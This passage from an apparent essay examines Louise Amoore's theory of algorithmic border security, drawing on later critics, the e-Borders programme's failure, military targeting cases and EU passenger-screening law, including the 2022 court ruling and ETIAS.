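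In the 2014 article, Amoore defines the incalculable as "that for which there can be no decision procedure in advance". She draws on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every formula of a certain logical system, whether it is provable. The proof supports her only as an analogy. It is about an infinite class of mathematical questions, and nobody has shown that questions about travellers belong to such a class. A border guard usually lacks evidence about a stranger's intentions, and a better algorithm wouldn't supply it.

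### What would this ask of a guard or a designer?

Amoore wants critics to examine the choices that go into a calculation, and she finds the nearest thing to real decisions in the room where designers write the rules. She gives no checklist for this, and one would hardly be consistent with her argument, since it would be another rule to apply. She also says she isn't proposing a "humanist project of proper ethical judgement".

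The demand to take responsibility is therefore clearest for designers. When the offline team picks an age range for the "drug mules route", they may be able to estimate from the data how many wrong stops to expect, but they have to decide for themselves how many are acceptable. Taking responsibility would presumably mean treating that as their own choice, recording the reasons and disagreements, and letting the guard see them alongside the flag.

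Suppose a guard sees a flag on a student returning from a long stay with grandparents in Lahore. The guard could detain the student because of the flag. Or the guard could ask about the trip, be open to an answer the rule didn't cover, and take responsibility for what happens next.

Amoore's wording sometimes goes further than this, as when she says that a responsible decision would have to be made "independently from knowledge", which sounds like permission to ignore evidence. Derrida's essay *Force of Law* has a more workable version, in which a judge has to follow the law and also judge each case afresh, as if the law had not already settled it. A guard could likewise take the flag into account and still take responsibility for the decision.

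Officials would have good reason to avoid this sort of responsibility. Amoore discusses an Italian court's 2012 conviction of six scientists and a civil protection official after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. She reads the case as a sign that the authorities now punish experts for failing to infer enough from incomplete data. The example isn't perfect, because the panel had said that minor shocks do not raise the risk of a major earthquake, which is closer to a reassurance than to an admission of ignorance. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. Still, a guard could expect far more blame for waving through a flagged traveller who then attacked someone than for detaining an innocent student.

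### Old habits in the sense of what looks wrong

Robin James, the philosopher who writes It's Her Factory, accepts much of Amoore's description but points out that people learn what "looks out of place" through repeated experience of places built for some kinds of people and not others. James's example is a building that has only men's and women's toilets. Its designers assumed that everyone inside would be a man or a woman, so anyone who is neither will seem not to belong. Even if analysts stop working from the frequency of past events, the past and its exclusions still influence their judgments through habits of perception. James calls this background of habit a "horizon", a term borrowed from philosophy.

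Amoore can accept most of this, and her own material supports it. In *Lines of Sight*, she rejects the US government's claim that screening by behaviour avoids racial profiling. In 2007 the British government refused an American proposal to require visas of Britons "of Pakistani origin", but agreed to screen travellers instead. Amoore thinks the screening made much the same distinction by other means. In 2014 she added that details of past plots remain in the software. In the 1990s, American airports used a system that selected passengers for checks of their hold luggage, partly because of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. It selected nine of the September 11 hijackers, but their plan did not involve a bomb in the hold.

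James's point is a bigger problem for Amoore's remedy than for her diagnosis. If guards rely less on scores and more on their own judgement, their prejudices may matter more. Amoore could answer that a gut feeling is also a kind of rule, which the guard learned by habit and applies without thinking, so it also fails Derrida's standard. Art would then have a more definite purpose, to disturb the habits behind the feeling. But a guard with a queue of passengers may not be able to tell a fresh judgement from a prejudice, and with a written rule an outsider can at least count the people stopped under it.

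### Is potentiality assumed, and is art enough?

The Critical Genealogies Collaboratory is a research group at the University of Oregon whose participants include Colin Koopman, a philosopher who also reviewed the book. In its rough, unsigned notes on the last chapter, *Amoore, 'Politics of Possibility', Chapter 6* (2015), the group raises the suspicion that Amoore needs potentiality to exist because criticism would otherwise have no basis. It asks why software could not eventually cover every future, and mentions that Amazon can predict what a customer will buy from the purchases of similar customers. It also asks whether anything critics describe thereby becomes another possibility for the software to include.

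The e-Borders team's trouble with ski routes partly answers the sceptic. Their rule was incomplete, since it didn't account for injured skiers until the false alarms appeared. But the team then added the routes, as the sceptic would expect. The case shows that rules leave things out, but Amoore makes the stronger claim that no set of rules could ever capture a life. She relies on Deleuze and Agamben for this, and a reader who doesn't share their view of life has little reason to accept it. Much of her criticism doesn't depend on that claim, however. She can criticise a rule for flagging long stays in Pakistan because the rule could have been different and it harms people who have done nothing wrong.

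Another question in the notes is whether a politics based on art is "realist enough", since it suggests that the world could be otherwise without saying how it should be. Amoore anticipates part of this in *Lines of Sight*, where she objects to social scientists who dismiss art as "merely cultural". On her account, people have to notice a practice before they can contest it, and artists are good at making them notice. This is a fair defence of art as a starting point, but a traveller on a no-fly list needs to know who can remove their name and on what grounds, and neither Landy's production line nor Derrida's account of decision explains this.

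## How have reviewers and later events treated the argument?

Duke University Press quotes praise from two reviews on its page for Amoore's book. Colin Koopman called it "theoretically sophisticated, empirically engaged, and highly relevant" in *Theory & Event*, and Maj Grasten found it "very empirically rich and nuanced" in *Political Studies Review*. Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so they don't show whether either reviewer had any doubts. Marijn Hoijtink, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, reviewed the book for the philosophy journal *Krisis* in *Risk, Commerce, Authority* (2014). Hoijtink was studying how companies' involvement in security blurs the line between public and private, which is also a theme of Amoore's first chapter. Other scholars' research on the same systems, and what happened to those systems, tested the book harder than these reviews did.

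### Other work on uncertain futures

Scholars in critical security studies examine who defines a threat, how they do it and how this affects people. Around 2010, several of them were writing about dangers that nobody can predict. In *Politics of Catastrophe*, Aradau and van Munster treat catastrophe as a way of governing events that may strike without warning and do irreversible damage, including terrorism, pandemics and climate change. They argue that people have to imagine and "inhabit" an unknown future before they can act on it, as emergency planners do when they rehearse their response to an attack. Marieke de Goede's *Speculative Security* (2012) is about how officials pursuing terrorist money act on suspicious payments and connections before any violence has happened.

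In 2010 the geographer Ben Anderson distinguished precaution and preemption from preparedness, in which governments accept that some disasters will happen and get ready to limit the damage. Nearly all the cases Amoore examines in detail are examples of preemption. Floods, which she also mentions, fit less well, because planners often have long records of past floods and much of their work is preparedness.

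Amoore differs from the others mainly in her attention to software and the people who write its rules, which is also where she is most open to challenge. In *A Politics of Redeployment*, O'Grady mentions the view, which O'Grady associates with Amoore's book, that digital technology opened up entirely new logics of calculation in security, as well as the view that it reworked existing ones.

O'Grady's case is the British fire service, which a 2004 law had pushed towards preventing fires as well as putting them out. Its analysts used MOSAIC, a database that the credit-checking company Experian had built to profile consumers. They plotted three years of fires on a map of lifestyles, which showed things like where smokers lived, and used the result to decide which homes to visit to fit alarms. One analyst explained the weakness of this method by imagining an old woman on an affluent street who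 sleeps in her dining room because she can't climb the stairs, and who would not show up in the street's profile. The analysts therefore also consulted paper charts about people who had died in fires. Keeping those records out of the software helped the service avoid trouble with data protection law.

This looks more like the second view. House fires are common enough to provide useful statistics, and the fire service was doing roughly what an insurer does, with better maps. But de Goede found that credit-checking data was also used to identify potential terrorists, where there are far fewer past cases to learn from. The way officials use the data is probably more novel than the data or the software. O'Grady also concludes that authority did not pass from public bodies to private ones, and that the two now interact in new ways, which supports Amoore's objection to the word "privatised".

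### Is the calculation new?

In *The (Big) Data-security assemblage* (2015), Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke argue that critics of surveillance have been too willing to believe the security agencies' talk of a data revolution. Aradau is a scholar of international politics and Blanke works in digital humanities, and both were then at King's College London. They argue that the agencies' algorithms belong to established probabilistic methods, and they cite a view common among computer scientists that recent gains came from having more data, not from a single scientific breakthrough. Because the agencies' methods are secret, Aradau and Blanke can only assume that the American National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ use much the same techniques as universities and companies. The assumption is reasonable, since the agencies recruit the same kinds of specialist.

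Their best example comes from a data-mining textbook by Jure Leskovec and colleagues. In it, investigators suspect any two people who were at the same hotel on two separate days. There are a billion people, 100,000 hotels and 1,000 days of records, and everyone spends one day in 100 at a hotel chosen at random. On a given day, the chance that two particular people are both at hotels is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that they are at the same hotel is 100,000 times smaller, or one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The chance that this happens on both of two given days is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸.

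That seems small enough to make any match alarming. But there are about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of people and 5 × 10⁵ pairs of days, so the expected number of suspicious pairs is

5 × 10¹⁷ × 5 × 10⁵ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 250,000.

Nobody in the example is plotting anything. If the investigators kept records for 2,000 days instead, the number of pairs of days would quadruple and they would have about a million suspicious pairs.

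Officials had defended mass collection by saying they needed the whole haystack to find the needle. Former FBI director Robert Mueller told Congress that narrowing surveillance might remove the piece of information that would prevent "the next Boston", a reference to the 2013 marathon bombing. Aradau and Blanke reply that collecting more data can make the search worse. They draw on the computer scientist Edward Felten, who showed that following fewer links outward from a suspect's phone number gives better results than following more. In Felten's view, the NSA's typical algorithms are designed to test a suspicion an analyst already has, and are poor at finding new suspects and at clearing innocent people.

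Part of the reason is that attackers are rare. A search engine can learn the meaning of common words from billions of web pages, but attackers are more like rare words, which statistical methods tend to neglect. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand what makes a person suspicious, such as calling a certain number in Maryland. David Wolpert and William Macready proved more generally that, without assumptions about the data, no algorithm predicts new cases better than random guessing.

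All this weakens the agencies' claims more than Amoore's, because she never said that the software finds terrorists. The need to choose suspicious features by hand even supports her view that human judgement goes into every rule. But Aradau and Blanke give critics an argument that she mostly passes over. Amoore says that false alarms can never be errors in the system's own terms, but Aradau and Blanke point out that computer scientists count them as errors and have long known that mass searches produce them. Lawyers can use this argument in court. Felten's evidence helped to persuade an American appeals court in 2015 that the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records was unlawful.

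Two years later, in *Governing others*, Aradau and Blanke (2017) argued that something had changed after all. The new figure is the anomaly, a record that stands out from the rest without matching any known kind of threat. In an invented example, a phone makes an average of 20 calls a day, with a standard deviation of 5. Software would flag a day with 45 calls, which is five standard deviations above the average. The calculation shows that the day was unusual, but the reason could be a death in the family.

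An association rule finds people who resemble earlier suspects. Anomaly detection picks out people who differ from those around them or from their own past behavior, so the analyst doesn't need to know beforehand what an enemy looks like. Aradau and Blanke call this a "mutation in the logics of security". But statisticians were publishing tests for outliers well before 1970, so the mathematics isn't new. The 2015 and 2017 articles are compatible if the methods are familiar but security agencies now use them to decide who counts as a stranger. If so, Amoore was right that officials had changed how they justify suspicion, though she was wrong to the extent that she thought the mathematics had changed.

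### From written rules to machine learning

Amoore revised her own account in the same period. She and Rita Raley introduced a special issue of the journal *Security Dialogue* with *Securing with algorithms* (2017). They write that the data-mining algorithms available in 2001 mostly looked for patterns in transactions, from which people could generate rules to detect future events, whereas machine-learning systems "find, learn and apply new rules" themselves. They say that rules written in advance remained extremely important, but that the historical significance of the newer, learned kind was hard to overstate.

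Their position on novelty is more careful than the subtitle of the 2013 book. They deny that algorithmic security is entirely new and trace it back to the Cold War, when strategists hoped that the definiteness of an algorithm could help them cope with a dangerous world. But they still think the newer systems can detect events without traditional statistical criteria of risk, which is hard to reconcile with Aradau and Blanke's 2015 argument that machine learning is itself statistical.

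Machine learning makes one of Amoore's earlier proposals harder to carry out. The e-Borders designers could tell her why they had argued about an age range, because somebody had to pick one. If a model learns from past cases which combinations of age, route and payment to flag, its designers may never discuss that choice. People still choose the training data, the type of algorithm and the threshold for a match. Suppose a model gives every passenger a score from 0 to 1. A cut-off of 0.9 flags 500 people, and a cut-off of 0.8 flags 5,000. Someone has to decide how many innocent people may be stopped, as the e-Borders team did. But the guard at the desk learns even less about why a particular person was flagged.

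A common answer is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the machine proposes. Amoore and Raley doubt that this settles who is responsible, because the person sees only what the algorithm has brought forward and can't meaningfully examine how it did so. They want an ethics that covers people and software together. Their account describes the guard's position well, but if responsibility is spread across engineers, officials and a model, the engineers and officials can blame each other or the model, and a wrongly detained traveller needs a particular body to complain to.

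Amoore developed the argument further in *Cloud Ethics* (2020), whose cases include a surgical robot at a British cancer hospital and ICITE, a shared cloud system for American intelligence agencies. In a review, Erin McElroy contrasts Amoore with the many critics who think opening the "black boxes" of algorithmic decisions would make them accountable. Amoore doubts that anyone can give a complete account of how an algorithm reached its output or how a person reached a decision. She wants an ethics that doesn't depend on such an account.

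Amoore keeps her older idea of potentiality in this later work. In *Machine Learning Political Orders* (2023), she argues that when a model reduces a political question to a single output, it shuts out other claims people might have made. This is close to her earlier complaint that a risk score leaves out what a life may become. But she no longer assumes that somebody wrote the rule and could be asked about it. Her interviews with border designers were some of her best material, and nothing quite replaces them for a neural network.

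### The book in recent work on military targeting

In *Death by Data* (2025), Andrew Fitzgerald, a media scholar at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States, applies Amoore's ideas to targeted killing. Fitzgerald cites her "logics of possibility" to explain why collecting data encourages action, and quotes her account (p. 65) of a norm that is "always in a process of becoming". Both support a Marxist argument that companies and armies now turn lives into data they can process without knowing the person, just as employers once turned particular people's work into interchangeable labour. Amoore also gives business a large role, but she doesn't derive security practices from capitalism in this way.

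Fitzgerald's first case is the American drone programme. Daniel Hale, an intelligence analyst in Afghanistan, helped locate targets from mobile phone data collected by equipment on the drones, and later went to prison for leaking documents about the programme. According to a leaked Pentagon report, nearly 90 per cent of the people killed in one five-month period were not the intended targets. This is evidence of what a system did, which Amoore's interviews with designers could not provide. But the phones were used to find known suspects who were already on a kill list, so the case provides little evidence about inferring a threat from the records of strangers.

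Israel's use of AI in Gaza is closer to what Amoore describes, since the software helped to generate the targets. An analyst in the unit responsible compared the work to a factory and said there was "no time to delve deep into the target". A human approved the targets but had little chance to judge them. Fitzgerald concludes, as Amoore and Raley do, that human oversight can be an illusion. The analyst's remark also suggests a simpler cause than the nature of algorithms. The unit was judged on how many targets it produced, and commanders could change that measure.

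### What became of e-Borders?

Amoore's most detailed evidence comes from people who told her in 2009 how e-Borders was meant to work. The Home Office ended Raytheon's contract in July 2010, more than a year before her article on the system appeared in print. In December 2015 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that the department had spent at least £830 million on e-Borders and its successors since 2003, including a £150 million settlement with Raytheon. The department had planned to collect advance data on nearly everyone travelling to Britain, but by then it was receiving data on 86 per cent and still relied on IBM's pilot system, Semaphore.

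The failure weakens any reading of Amoore in which a seamless system was already sorting travellers at every British airport. It also complicates her claim that contractors extend the power of the state. The government kept enough formal control to dismiss its main contractor, but it paid heavily to do so and was left with the technology it had meant to replace.

Her account of how officials reason holds up better. The designers did argue about the drug mules route, whether or not the finished product worked. The collapse did not discredit the aim either, since the Home Office went on to spend hundreds of millions of pounds on successor programmes. Amoore could reasonably say she would expect this of a government that no longer judges security measures by their record. But there is a more ordinary explanation, since governments often persist with failed computer projects in health and welfare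 too, where preemption plays no part.

Evidence of how e-Borders affected travellers is still missing. Assessing this would require knowing how many people each rule flagged, what the guards did in response and how often the rule was right. Neither Amoore's interviews nor the auditors' total for spending can provide that information.

### European rules on passenger screening

In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the law that makes airlines hand over passenger name records. The judges noted that officials had individually reviewed the people picked out by automated checks in 2018 and 2019 and found that at least five out of six were wrong matches. At best, then, about 17 per cent of the matches were correct, a measure known as "confidence" in association rules.

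The court upheld the law but read it narrowly. Authorities must set their criteria in advance, and may not use self-learning systems that can change those criteria without human intervention or review. The criteria must not discriminate, and must take account of facts that suggest a person's innocence as well as facts that arouse suspicion. A staff member must review each match. The court also ruled out keeping every passenger's data for five years. After six months, authorities may keep only the records of people with some objective connection to terrorism or serious crime.

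This ruling counts somewhat against Amoore's scepticism about legal limits. The limit on storage doesn't address her point that a rule can outlast the data behind it, but the court also regulated the rules themselves. It said that people must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court, though officials need not disclose the criteria during the administrative procedure. This partly addresses her worry that travellers can't dispute a flag. The ruling also requires European passenger screening to stay closer to the written rules described in the 2013 book than to the self-learning systems in her later work.

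The next large system is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which will require travellers who don't need a visa to apply online before a short visit. The EU adopted the law in 2018 and, after several delays, announced in 2025 that operations would start in the last quarter of 2026, which is too recent for a useful record of results.

ETIAS compares each application with watchlists and police databases, and also applies "screening rules", which the law describes as an algorithm for profiling. The rules combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. If an application matches, a national official must assess it individually and may not refuse it automatically because of the match.

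An insurer could ask about several of these categories. The law also bases the rules partly on statistics, such as abnormal rates of overstaying or of refusal at the border for a particular group of travellers. For irregular migration, ETIAS therefore relies on the kind of frequency that Amoore thought was becoming less important. For security threats, the law lets member states supply evidence about specific risks, which leaves more room for the imagined dangers that interest her. The same automated check could assess an applicant for both kinds of risk.
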